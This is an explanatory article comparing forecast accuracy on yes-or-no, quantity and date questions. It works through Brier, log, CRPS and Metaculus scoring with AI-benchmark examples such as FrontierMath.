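# How forecast accuracy differs between yes-or-no, quantity and date questions

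## The three question types and how they relate

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events and later checking them against what happened. Hobbyists, professionals, subject experts and now AI systems all do it. Their questions are mostly of three types: whether something will happen, how large a number will be, and when an event will occur. Someone who is good at one type may not be good at the others, and accuracy is hard to compare across types because each calls for a different kind of answer.

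FrontierMath makes a convenient example. It is a benchmark, or standard test, made of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Around the end of 2024 the best AI score went from 2% to 24% with the arrival of OpenAI's o3 model. Anyone wondering what would come next could put the question in three ways:

- Will an AI system score above 85% before 2026?
- What will the best score be on December 31, 2025?
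- When will an AI system first reach 85%?

All three types of question have been asked, in some form, about AI performance on the FrontierMath benchmark. On Metaculus, a website that collects and combines public forecasts, 293 forecasters answered the yes-or-no question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* and a smaller group answered the quantity question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Mantic, a site that lists forecasting questions, asked in which year an AI would reach 85%. The yes-or-no question resolved No. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. An AI passed 85% in 2026, when Anthropic's model scored 87% on the first three of the test's four tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable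 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

"Will an AI score above 85% before 2026?" is a binary question. It resolves yes or no, and the forecaster answers with one probability. It is also a deadline question, a binary question of the form "will X happen by date D?" "What will the best score be?" is a quantity question, which the forecaster answers with a probability distribution over a future number, or a few points on that distribution. "When will an AI first reach 85%?" is a date question, which the forecaster answers with a distribution over dates. Platforms often call quantity questions "numeric" and use "continuous" for both quantity and date questions.

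### What the forecaster submits

On a binary question, Metaculus users drag a slider to a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a quantity or date question, they shape a bell curve over a range of values. They can combine up to four such curves with different weights if, for example, they think the likely dates cluster around next year and a decade from now. The site added curve-based answers in December 2016. *Me-calculus* (2016), its announcement, explained that each user has a fixed amount of probability to distribute, so a narrow curve scores higher if it is in the right place and lower if it isn't.

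Behind the slider, a binary forecast on Metaculus is a single number, while a quantity or date forecast is by default 201 numbers that trace the curve from one end of the range to the other, according to the site's developer documentation. Metaculus allows no more than 20% of the probability in any step between neighbouring points, so even the most certain forecaster has to spread the forecast over at least five of the 200 steps. For a test scored from 0 to 100, five steps cover 2.5 points.

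Other organisers ask for much less. The platform Foretell, in *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021), chose a best guess plus a range meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test in which AI models forecast the course of simulated strategy games, the models give five points of the distribution for each quantity. A forecast described as a distribution can therefore consist of anywhere from three numbers to 201.

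### Distributions, calibration and sharpness

A cumulative distribution F(x) gives the probability that the outcome is at or below x. When 15 people had answered the FrontierMath quantity question, Metaculus showed their combined forecast as 65.7, with 52 and 78.5 on either side. Those three numbers are points on a cumulative distribution: F(52) = 0.25, F(65.7) = 0.5 and F(78.5) = 0.75.

Reading the same curve the other way gives quantiles. A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability, so 52 is the 25% quantile here, and 65.7, the 50% quantile, is the median. The true score of 40.7 came in below the 25% quantile. That alone is no scandal, since an outcome ought to land there one time in four. (The estimate came down later. With 22 forecasters Metaculus showed 42.4%.)

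Judging whether such misses happen too often means checking calibration, which takes many questions. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) write in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* that events given probability p should happen with frequency p. Of 100 events given a 70% probability, about 70 should occur. Similarly, when forecasts are distributions, outcomes should fall below the 25% quantile a quarter of the time, below the median half the time, and so on for every quantile.

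Useful forecasts need to be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. A second forecaster says 10% on 150 of the days, 15 of which are wet, and 90% on the other 50, 45 of which are wet. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but far more helpful, because the forecasts are sharper. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts and not on the outcomes, so it is worth nothing by itself. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that a sharp forecast without calibration is not trustworthy.

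*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets out the standard aim, which is to make forecasts as sharp, or narrow, as possible while keeping them calibrated. A simulation in the paper shows why calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ, also with variance 1. One forecaster saw μ and gave exactly the right curve. Another ignored μ and always gave a curve centred on zero with variance 2. Both passed the usual calibration check, but the range that should hold the middle half of outcomes was about 1.35 units wide for the informed forecaster and 1.91 for the other.

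A third forecaster in the simulation aimed too high in some rounds, too low in others and was too vague in the rest, but still looked almost perfectly calibrated because the errors cancelled out. A good calibration record is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a forecaster is ideal.

### One belief, three answers

Let T be the date on which some event happens. The answer to a deadline question is P(T ≤ D), the probability that the event happens by date D, which is the value of T's cumulative distribution at D. A date forecast therefore contains an answer to every deadline question about the same event.

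A forecast of a date or quantity also gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions about deadlines or thresholds. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 marks a human expert baseline. On Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), 13 forecasters together gave a 25% quantile of September 4, 2026, a median of March 31, 2027, and a 0.9% chance of a date after 2029. This implies a 25% chance that an AI reaches that score by early September 2026, a 50% chance by the end of March 2027, and a 99.1% chance by the end of 2029. For the top score in a 2025 reasoning contest, Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) showed a median of about 24 and an 8.7% chance of more than 30. The forecast for the yes-or-no question "will the top score exceed 30?" is therefore 8.7%.

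A forecast distribution over dates or quantities can be converted into a yes-or-no probability, but a single yes-or-no probability is not enough to recover the distribution. If someone gives an event a 25% chance of happening by September 2026, their median date could be 2027 or 2040. Recovering the distribution requires a set of yes-or-no questions at successive deadlines or thresholds, and even that leaves gaps between them.

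Quantity and date questions connect too, when the quantity is a record that can only rise. The best score so far is at least 85% on a given day exactly when the date of first reaching 85% is no later than that day. So a single table of beliefs can supply all three answers. The numbers here are invented:

| Chance that the best score has reached | 50% | 70% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2025 | 40% | 15% | 5% |
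| by the end of 2026 | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| by the end of 2027 | 95% | 80% | 60% |

The deadline question about 85% before 2026 uses only the top-right cell, 5%. The quantity question about the end of 2026 uses the middle row, which puts the median a little above 70%. The date question about 85% uses the right-hand column, which puts the median in 2027. A coherent forecaster answers all three from the same belief, and the question type determines how much of that belief the answer reveals.

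The link between rows and columns does not hold for anything that can fall as well as rise. A share price can touch $100 in March and be at $80 on December 31, so "will it reach $100 by then?" and "will it be above $100 then?" are different questions. Small differences in wording also break this link. On Mantic, the date version of the FrontierMath question counts a score of "85% or higher", while a deadline version requires a score above 85.0%.

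Checking real forecasts for coherence also takes some guesswork. The early FrontierMath distribution showed only its quartiles, so the implied chance of a score above 85% depends on the assumed shape of the upper tail. A bell curve fitted to the upper half gives about 15%, or about 12% after excluding impossible scores above 100%. Anyone who shared that distribution and gave the binary question 3% would have contradicted themselves.

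### Why accuracy can differ all the same

For several reasons, a forecaster may be better at one type of question than another, even if the same belief can inform the answers to all three.

The three question types differ in how often they are written and in what they cover. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected resolved Metaculus questions with at least 100 forecasts each and found 1,758 binary questions, 349 quantity questions and only 139 date questions. The types also cover different kinds of uncertainty. Foretell, for example, chose its range format for things like the level of US–China trade and its single-probability format for things like a shooting conflict in the South China Sea. Question writers also have to consider how the answer will be looked up, because Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* rule out most questions that would take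 staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Benchmark designers filter even more strictly. *CivWorldBench*, for example, keeps only kinds of binary question whose answer is yes between 10% and 90% of the time, so a model can't score well on them just by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

A question's subject can easily affect forecast accuracy more than its type does. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right, but their median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. Both were quantity questions. Comparing either one with the survey's yes-or-no questions, which concerned OpenAI's official risk ratings, would therefore show very little about question types.

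People also form the answers differently. A single probability can come from a gut feeling or from a count of similar past cases. A distribution requires a centre, a width and some thought about the extremes, and a forecaster can get the centre right but badly misjudge the width. The developer documentation suggests that bots choose a few quantiles and join them with straight lines, so much of the submitted curve is interpolated. There is some evidence that skill at one type of question does not fully carry over to another. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI models on events in simulated worlds, found that rankings on binary and continuous questions were related, but some models ranked well on binary questions and lower on continuous ones.

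The question types are also scored differently. A binary forecast's score depends on the probability given to what happened, while a continuous forecast's score usually depends on the shape of the whole curve. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site scores a continuous forecast as if the question had been binary when the outcome falls outside the question's range.

The question types also differ in when and how they resolve. A quantity question usually resolves on a fixed day. A deadline question can resolve Yes early but has to wait for the deadline to resolve No. A date question may stay open until the event happens, so the date questions available for scoring tend to be about events that happened soon. Disputes about measurement also affect the types differently. A result reported in a note under the FrontierMath binary question on Metaculus was 49%, while Epoch AI recorded 40.7%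 for the year. Both are far below 85%, so the binary answer is No either way, but on the quantity question the gap of about eight points could determine which forecasters did well. Sometimes a question has no result. Metaculus annulled one about FrontierMath's hardest tier, which was part of a group on the best AI scores before September 2026.

### Where the evidence comes from

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open have the longest records. A typical quantity question on Good Judgment Open is *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Prize tournaments give everyone the same questions and a financial incentive to forecast well. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, for example, split $10,000 according to the forecasts standing on January 17. Expert panels ask specialists questions that may not resolve for decades.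 The best-known example is the tournament behind *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, and the largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, divide continuous outcomes into separate yes-or-no bets, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes. AI forecasting benchmarks score models on fixed or rolling sets of questions. One of them, FutureEval, ranks models on most open Metaculus questions alongside professional forecasters and the Metaculus crowd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

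Many of these sources also use multiple-choice questions, where the forecaster divides 100% probability among several named options. These questions appear below only where a study reports them alongside the three main types.

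## How scores on different question types can be compared

Comparisons between binary and continuous forecasts usually rely on the fact that the CRPS, a popular score for continuous forecasts, is an average of the Brier scores for a long series of yes-or-no questions. But those questions can be far easier than the ones forecasting platforms ask.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

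Some organisers add the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes", which doubles the Brier score. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) uses this doubled scale for data from ACE, a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The four forecasting systems in its example scored between 0.320 and 0.353. A reader who assumed the ordinary scale would think they did worse than always saying 50%. All Brier scores below are on the ordinary scale.

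The log score is ln(p), the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. A 70% forecast scores ln(0.7) = −0.36 if the event happens and ln(0.3) = −1.20 if it doesn't.

Brier and log scores differ most near certainty. If a forecaster raises a probability from 99% to 99.9% and is wrong, the Brier score hardly changes, from 0.980 to 0.998, but the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus chose log scores partly for this sensitivity, because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences.

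Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p = q. The second remains even for an honest, well-informed forecaster because the event is uncertain.

Some scores that look sensible fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability placed on what happened. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. Under this rule, a forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecaster does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the other.

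### Scoring a distribution

For a continuous forecast, the log score is ln(f(o)), where f is the probability density (the height of the forecast curve) and o is now the outcome itself. Suppose someone forecasts a benchmark score with a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the result is 65. The curve's height at 65 is 0.048 per point, so the log score is −3.03. If the organiser rescales the 0-to-100 range to run from 0 to 1, the same forecast has a height of 4.84 and a log score of +1.58. The value of a density-based log score is therefore meaningless until the units are fixed, although rescaling doesn't change the gap between two forecasters' scores on the same question.

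The CRPS works from the cumulative distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 when the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a shortcut for bell curves. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and z = (o − μ)/σ, and with Φ and φ as the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution and density, it reads:

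CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

In the example z is 1, so the CRPS is 5 × 0.602, or about 3.0 points. Lower is better here, as in most newer work according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), but Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for someone who names a single number with no uncertainty, it equals the size of the miss. The bell-curve forecaster therefore did about as well as someone who forecast exactly 62.

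Many forecasters give a few quantiles instead of a full curve. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, for a quantile q at level τ is τ(o − q) if the outcome o is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − o) if it is below. In the early FrontierMath forecast, the 25% quantile was 52 and the result was 40.7, so the loss was 0.75 × 11.3, or 8.5. For a result the same distance above 52, the loss would have been 0.25 × 11.3, or 2.8. Because of this three-to-one ratio, a forecaster minimizes their expected loss by putting the 25% quantile where they see a one-in-four chance of a lower result. The losses for the median and the 75% quantile of the same forecast were 12.5 and 9.5. Doubling the loss and averaging it over every level from 0 to 1 gives the CRPS again.

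A related formula, the interval score, covers forecasts given as a range, such as Foretell's 80% ranges. The score is the width of the range plus, if the outcome lands outside, 2/α times its distance from the range, where α is the intended chance of a miss. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point of distance adds ten to the score. A range of 40 to 70 scores 30 if the result is 65, and 30 + 10 × 5 = 80 if it is 75.

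Gneiting and Raftery used a simulation to show why an organiser needs such a formula and can't just check hit rates and widths. They compared three ways of drawing 95% ranges for a process whose volatility changes, with 100,000 forecasts each. In all three, the ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time. One method had the smallest average width, 3.79 against 4.00 for ranges taken from the true distribution, but a worse interval score, 10.64 against 9.55. Its average width was smaller because its ranges shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest.

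### The CRPS as an average of Brier scores

Take a quantity question and rescale it so that its range runs from 0 to 1. Pick a threshold t and ask, "Will the outcome be at or below t?" The forecaster's distribution already contains the answer, F(t). The yes-or-no question resolves to 1 if o ≤ t and to 0 otherwise, so its Brier score is (F(t) − 1{o ≤ t})². Averaging over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives

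∫₀¹ (F(t) − 1{o ≤ t})² dt,

which is the CRPS on the rescaled question. If the original range ran from a to b, the rescaled score is the CRPS in original units divided by b − a.

The FrontierMath forecast shows how much a Brier score can depend on the threshold in the question. The forecast's quartiles were 52, 65.7 and 78.5, and the result fell below all three. The question "Will the best score be at or below 52?" would therefore resolve Yes. The forecast gave that a 25% chance, so its Brier score would be 0.56. With a threshold of 65.7 the score would be 0.25, and with 78.5 it would be 0.06. The real binary question used a threshold of 85, and the forecast's implied 15% chance of a higher result gives a score of about 0.02. A bell curve through the quartiles has a CRPS of roughly 16 points, which is equivalent to an average Brier score of 0.16 across all thresholds from 0 to 100.

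The identity also has a version for questions with a few ordered bins, which made up some of the ACE questions. Merkle and Hartman describe an ordered Brier score that averages the squared errors at the boundaries between bins. Say a forecaster gives 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% to four bins and the second one comes true. The cumulative forecasts at the three boundaries are 10%, 40% and 80%, and the right answers are 0, 1 and 1. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.137. Swapping the last two probabilities puts more probability far from the correct bin and worsens the score to 0.177, even though the correct bin still has 30%.

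Metaculus converted quantity questions into yes-or-no questions for its 2024 bot tournament, mostly so that the bots could avoid a complicated interface. According to its *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, it replaced "What will US GDP be?" with questions such as "Will US GDP be >2%?" and "Will US GDP be >4%?" The conversion gives the question writer control over difficulty, because a couple of hand-picked thresholds can be much harder or easier to forecast than the average threshold across the full range.

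### Why equal scores can hide unequal skill

Complete ignorance costs less on a continuous question than on a binary one. On a binary question, the know-nothing answer of 50% scores 0.25. On a continuous question the natural equivalent is a flat curve, with F(t) = t. Below the outcome the squared error is t² and above it (1 − t)², so the CRPS is

∫₀ᵒ t² dt + ∫ₒ¹ (1 − t)² dt = (o³ + (1 − o)³)/3.

On a range scaled from 0 to 1, a flat probability curve has a CRPS of (o³ + (1 − o)³)/3, where o is the outcome. This is 0.083 for an outcome in the middle of the range and 0.333 for an outcome at either end. If outcomes are spread evenly over the range, o³ and (1 − o)³ each average 1/4, so the flat curve averages 1/6, or about 0.167. Real questions can come close to this average. When Metaculus compared Brier scores with CRPS on its AI questions in 2023, the flat curve scored 0.172. A CRPS of 0.17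 on continuous questions therefore doesn't show more skill than a Brier score of 0.25 on binary ones, because a forecaster who knows nothing can get about 0.17 with a flat curve and 0.25 by always answering 50%.

The flat curve does better because many of the threshold questions are easy. When outcomes are evenly spread, they fall below the 0.05 threshold only 5% of the time, which matches the probability the flat curve gives. A forecaster who reports an event's true probability, q, has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.0475 at 5%. A continuous question always includes many thresholds with probabilities near 0% or 100%, where the expected score is similarly low.

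Informed forecasters gain even more from this. Suppose the true distribution of an outcome is a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and a forecaster reports exactly that. The expected CRPS of a calibrated bell curve is σ/√π, here about 2.8 points. The forecaster's knowledge is the same in every row of this table:

| What the organiser asks | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Will the outcome be at or below 60? | 0.25 |
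| Will it be at or below 70? | 0.022 |
| Every threshold from 50 to 70, averaged | 0.137 |
| The quantity, on a range of 0 to 100 | 0.028 |
| The quantity, on a range of 0 to 200 | 0.014 |

About 97% of the expected CRPS comes from the 20 points between 50 and 70. The other thresholds on the 0-to-100 range add almost nothing to the total but still count in the average. Stretching the range to 200 adds another hundred easy thresholds and halves the score. The effect can be larger still for dates, where the end of the range is often arbitrary. A calibrated forecaster with a standard deviation of two years expects a score of 0.056 if the question covers 20 years and 0.014 if it covers 80. (This assumes the event has happened. An unresolved date question has no outcome to put into the formula.)

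Binary questions have their own version of the problem, as the second row of the table shows. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.16 has an incentive to skip any question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because answering would worsen their average in expectation. The average Brier score on a set of binary questions thus depends partly on how many had probabilities near 50%.

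### Skill scores and the choice of baseline

The usual first step is to convert each score to a skill score, the proportion by which a forecast improves on a baseline. For scores where zero is perfect, this is 1 − S/S_ref, where S is the forecaster's average score and S_ref is the baseline's. A Brier score of 0.15 against a baseline of 0.25 gives a skill of 40%, as does a CRPS of 0.10 against a baseline of 1/6. By this measure the two performances are equal, although the raw Brier score is 50% higher than the raw CRPS.

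How much a forecaster appears to improve on a baseline depends on which baseline is used. If 10% of a set of binary questions resolve Yes, someone who always forecasts 10% averages a Brier score of 0.09. That is 64% better than always forecasting 50%, but no better than forecasting the base rate. Weather forecasters have a good baseline in the historical record. Gneiting and Raftery's example is a smoothed record of past July 4 maximum temperatures in Seattle. Questions about AI policy or a coup rarely have such a record. Merkle and Hartman consider recoding mixed questions by whether the status quo continues, but point out that questions about continuous quantities have no obvious status quo.

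A flat curve is always available as a baseline, but it is usually a weak one. Metaculus calls it "pretty easy to beat". But on a 0-to-100 range with a result of 40.7, a flat curve scores 0.09, clearly better than the early FrontierMath crowd's 0.16. A single comparison like this is noisy. Peter Muehlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, illustrates the problem with the sum of two dice. A perfect forecast gives less probability than a flat forecast to 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, so it beats the flat forecast only two times in three.

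Skill scores don't remove the effect of the range either. For the bell curve centred on 60, the flat curve's expected score is 0.096 on a range of 100 and 0.124 on a range of 200. Extending the range from 100 to 200 raises the forecaster's skill score from 71% to 89%, even though the forecast is the same.

Skill scores can also reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For example, if an organiser divides each question's CRPS by the flat curve's CRPS on that question, a given error counts four times as much when the outcome lands in the middle, where the flat curve scores 0.083, as when it lands at an end, where it scores 0.333. Forecasters can then improve their expected result by shifting probability towards the middle. Dividing by a constant such as 0.25,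 or subtracting the baseline, keeps the score proper. For Brier skill scores based on observed frequencies, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Comparing people on the same question

Difficulty matters much less if forecasters are compared only with others who answered the same question. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, which on a binary question is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it 80% and two others gave it 60% and 50%. The first person's log score is −0.22 and the others average −0.60, so the first person's Peer score is +38. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so the difference stays about the same. The units of a continuous question cancel in the same way,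 so stretching the range has almost no effect.

The main drawback of Peer scores is that they can't show whether people in general forecast some question types better than others, because the scores on every question add up to zero by construction. They can only show whether a particular person does better on, say, dates than on binary questions relative to the competition. The competition may also differ between question types. If casual users avoid questions that require shaping a curve, the remaining forecasters are harder to beat, and an equally good forecaster will get a lower Peer score on continuous questions.

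Sempere and Lawsen found further problems with relative scores based on the Brier score. If the crowd forecasts 5% and the event doesn't happen, even a forecast of 0% beats the crowd's by only 0.0025. A forecaster who wants a high average relative score therefore has reason to avoid such questions. If the platform adds up relative scores instead of averaging them, users gain by copying the crowd on questions they know nothing about, because the crowd's average forecast scores at least as well as its average member. Relative scores also discourage people from sharing what they know.

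A head-to-head score applies the same idea to two forecasters or two teams. In *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, Metaculus took the median forecast of a team of bots and the median of a team of professionals, kept only the questions both teams had answered, and averaged the differences in log score. It tested for statistical significance with a weighted paired t-test. Metaculus reported −11.3 for the bots in the third quarter of 2024 and −8.9 in the fourth. On binary questions, −11.3 means the bots typically gave about 11% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, for instance 53% instead of 60%.

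This is probably the fairest way to test whether bots trail people by more on one question type than on another. But the types are scored in different units, which becomes a problem when an organiser pools them. By the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had binary, numeric and multiple-choice questions in the same tournament. A pooled average depends on the mix of questions and on how many points of log probability are treated as equal to one point of log density.

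### How Metaculus puts both types on one scale

Metaculus puts different question types on a fixed common scale with its Baseline score, which measures the improvement over a know-nothing forecast. For binary questions the formula is 100 × (log₂(p) + 1), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. An 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

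For continuous questions, Metaculus gives the formula as

100 × (ln(f(o)) − ln(b))/2,

where f is the density on the rescaled range and b is the density of the flat baseline. That is 1 if the question has fixed ends, 0.95 if one end is open and 0.9 if both are, because the baseline puts 5% beyond each open end. The bell curve centred on 60, with its log score of 1.58 at a result of 65, earns about +79.

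Metaculus divides continuous scores by 2 so that their average will be roughly the same as that of binary scores. The worst possible continuous score in the current FAQ, −230, still reflects this division. It equals 100 × ln(0.01)/2, where 0.01 is the floor that Metaculus adds to every density. The listed limits for continuous Peer scores, ±408, show that Metaculus halves those too.

Across all resolved questions up to November 2023, the average Baseline score was +13 for both binary and continuous questions. Metaculus chose the scale to make these averages match, so they don't show that its users are equally good at both types. The lowest and highest possible scores still differ. They are −897 and +99.9 for a binary forecast, and −230 and +183 for a continuous one. A continuous forecast's Baseline score also depends on the question's range. Doubling the range adds 100 × ln(2)/2, or about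 35 points, to the score of the same forecast, because it doubles the forecast's rescaled density.

Early resolution also complicates the comparison, because Metaculus averages scores over the whole period a question was meant to be open and counts the time after resolution as zero. This mostly affects deadline questions that resolve Yes. Someone who gave 99% to an event that happened in the first week of a year-long question gets about +2 instead of +99.

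The rule encourages honest forecasts, even though it looks unfair. In Metaculus's example, a worker thinks there is a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Without the zeros, the honest strategy has an expected score of +36, while forecasting 99% in the first week and 5% afterwards has an expected score of +68. With the zeros, the expected scores are +56 for the honest strategy and +48 for the other. Researchers who only want to measure accuracy can avoid this problem by using Metaculus's spot scores, which use the forecast standing at one chosen moment.

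### When the log score and the CRPS disagree

Even on a single question with a fixed range, two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose the outcome of a 0-to-100 question is 60. One forecaster submitted a narrow bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 2, and the other a wide one centred on 40, with a standard deviation of 20.

| | Narrow curve, 10 points off | Wide curve, 20 points off |
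|---|---|---|
| CRPS in points (lower is better) | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| Log score on the rescaled range (higher is better) | −9.5 | +0.2 |
| Metaculus Baseline score | −230 | about +10 |

The narrow forecaster has the better CRPS but a much worse log score. For a bell curve, the log score falls with the square of the miss measured in standard deviations. The narrow forecaster missed by five standard deviations, which lowers the log score by 5²/2 = 12.5, while the wide forecaster missed by one, which lowers it by only 0.5. The CRPS of a narrow curve is never much more than the distance to the outcome. Someone who put 100% on exactly 50 would have a CRPS of 10 here, but a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus's floor on densities prevents infinite losses, but a forecaster still needs many good forecasts to make up for a score of −230.

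The choice of score matters when comparing question types because overprecision is common in continuous forecasts and can look like a minor flaw when measured by CRPS. In its 2023 analysis of AI questions, Metaculus compared its ordinary Community Prediction with a second aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and pushed the result towards the extremes. Its researchers described the two as roughly level on CRPS for continuous questions, but the second did worse on the log score. The crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, and making the forecast more extreme increased that overconfidence.

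Gneiting and Raftery measured the effect with 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from five weather simulations whose results tended to be too close together, so the true pressure often fell outside their range. The researchers widened the forecasts by multiplying the standard deviation by various factors, and checked which factor gave the best average score. The best factor was 1.62 by CRPS and 2.41 by log score, which was higher largely because of a few cases where the five simulations nearly agreed but were wrong.

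The argument for the log score is that only the probability a forecaster placed on or near the true value should count. The statistician José Bernardo made this argument in 1979 and showed that, under mild conditions, any proper score with this property is a version of the log score. The argument for the CRPS is that near misses deserve credit. If the outcome is 60, a forecaster who put most of the probability at 58 knew more than one who put it at 20. Gneiting and Raftery find this especially desirable for forecasts with several peaks. In a Metaculus survey on scoring, however, many users found distance-based scores unintuitive for two-peaked forecasts, though they also disliked that the log score gives no credit for near misses. Responses were fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the log score.

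## Yes-or-no questions: base rates, question selection and time horizon

On binary questions, crowds easily beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. But most binary questions resolve No, and a forecaster who knows only that can also beat 0.25. In Metaculus's tournament for AI bots in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the binary questions resolved No. Metaculus says this pattern is common and puts the share on its main feed at 70%.

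Suppose a forecaster says 20% for every question in a set like the tournament's, with 20% resolving Yes. Each No scores 0.2² = 0.04 and each Yes scores 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. That is 36% better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. In general, always forecasting the share q that resolves Yes gives an average score of q(1 − q), which is also the expected score of any calibrated forecast of q.

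How low this score goes depends on the subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, counted outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The table lists some of those counts alongside the Metaculus figures.

| Questions | Resolved Yes | Score for always forecasting that share |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bot tournament, spring 2025 | 20% | 0.16 |
| Kalshi, weather | 24.0% | 0.18 |
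| Metaculus main feed, 2025 | about 30% | 0.21 |
| Polymarket, politics | 30.7% | 0.21 |
| Kalshi, all subjects | 38.1% | 0.24 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency | 44.3% | 0.25 |

Yes-or-no questions resolve No more often than Yes partly because organisers split questions with several possible answers into separate contracts. "Who will win best actress?" becomes one contract per nominee, and all but one must resolve No. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) report that the average Kalshi event had 3.7 traded contracts on its final day.

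### Track records against the base rate

The fullest Metaculus figures date from spring 2023. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.127 on 1,735 resolved questions, averaged over the whole time each question was open. About 34% of binary questions had resolved Yes, so always forecasting 34% would have scored 0.224, while always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. The Community Prediction improved on these scores by 43% and 49%, so the base rate explains little of its success. Even 0.224 is a demanding benchmark, because nobody knew the 34% in advance. A rule that set each forecast from earlier outcomes in the same categories scored 0.247, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

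The crowd's record on AI was much weaker. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 binary questions and argues that chance can't explain it, since random guessing averages 0.33. But a forecaster can beat random guessing by knowing only the base rate. On the 46 resolved questions in the narrower category "artificial intelligence", the crowd scored 0.234 in April 2023. About 36.5% of that category's questions had resolved Yes, and always forecasting 36.5% would have scored 0.232, so the crowd showed no skill beyond the base rate on those questions. It may still have been well calibrated. In the analysis of 64 questions, about half of the 50% confidence intervals included perfect calibration, as expected from a well-calibrated crowd.

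Good Judgment is best known for its superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 Brier scores on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public. We can't tell how much skill either score reflects without knowing what share of the questions resolved Yes.

ForecastBench has since changed its scoring to adjust for easy questions. It estimates each question's difficulty, subtracts that estimate from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* explains. Since March 2026, its leaderboard has shown 100 × (1 − √S), where S is the average adjusted score, so an S of 0.25 becomes 50 and an S of 0.09 becomes 70.

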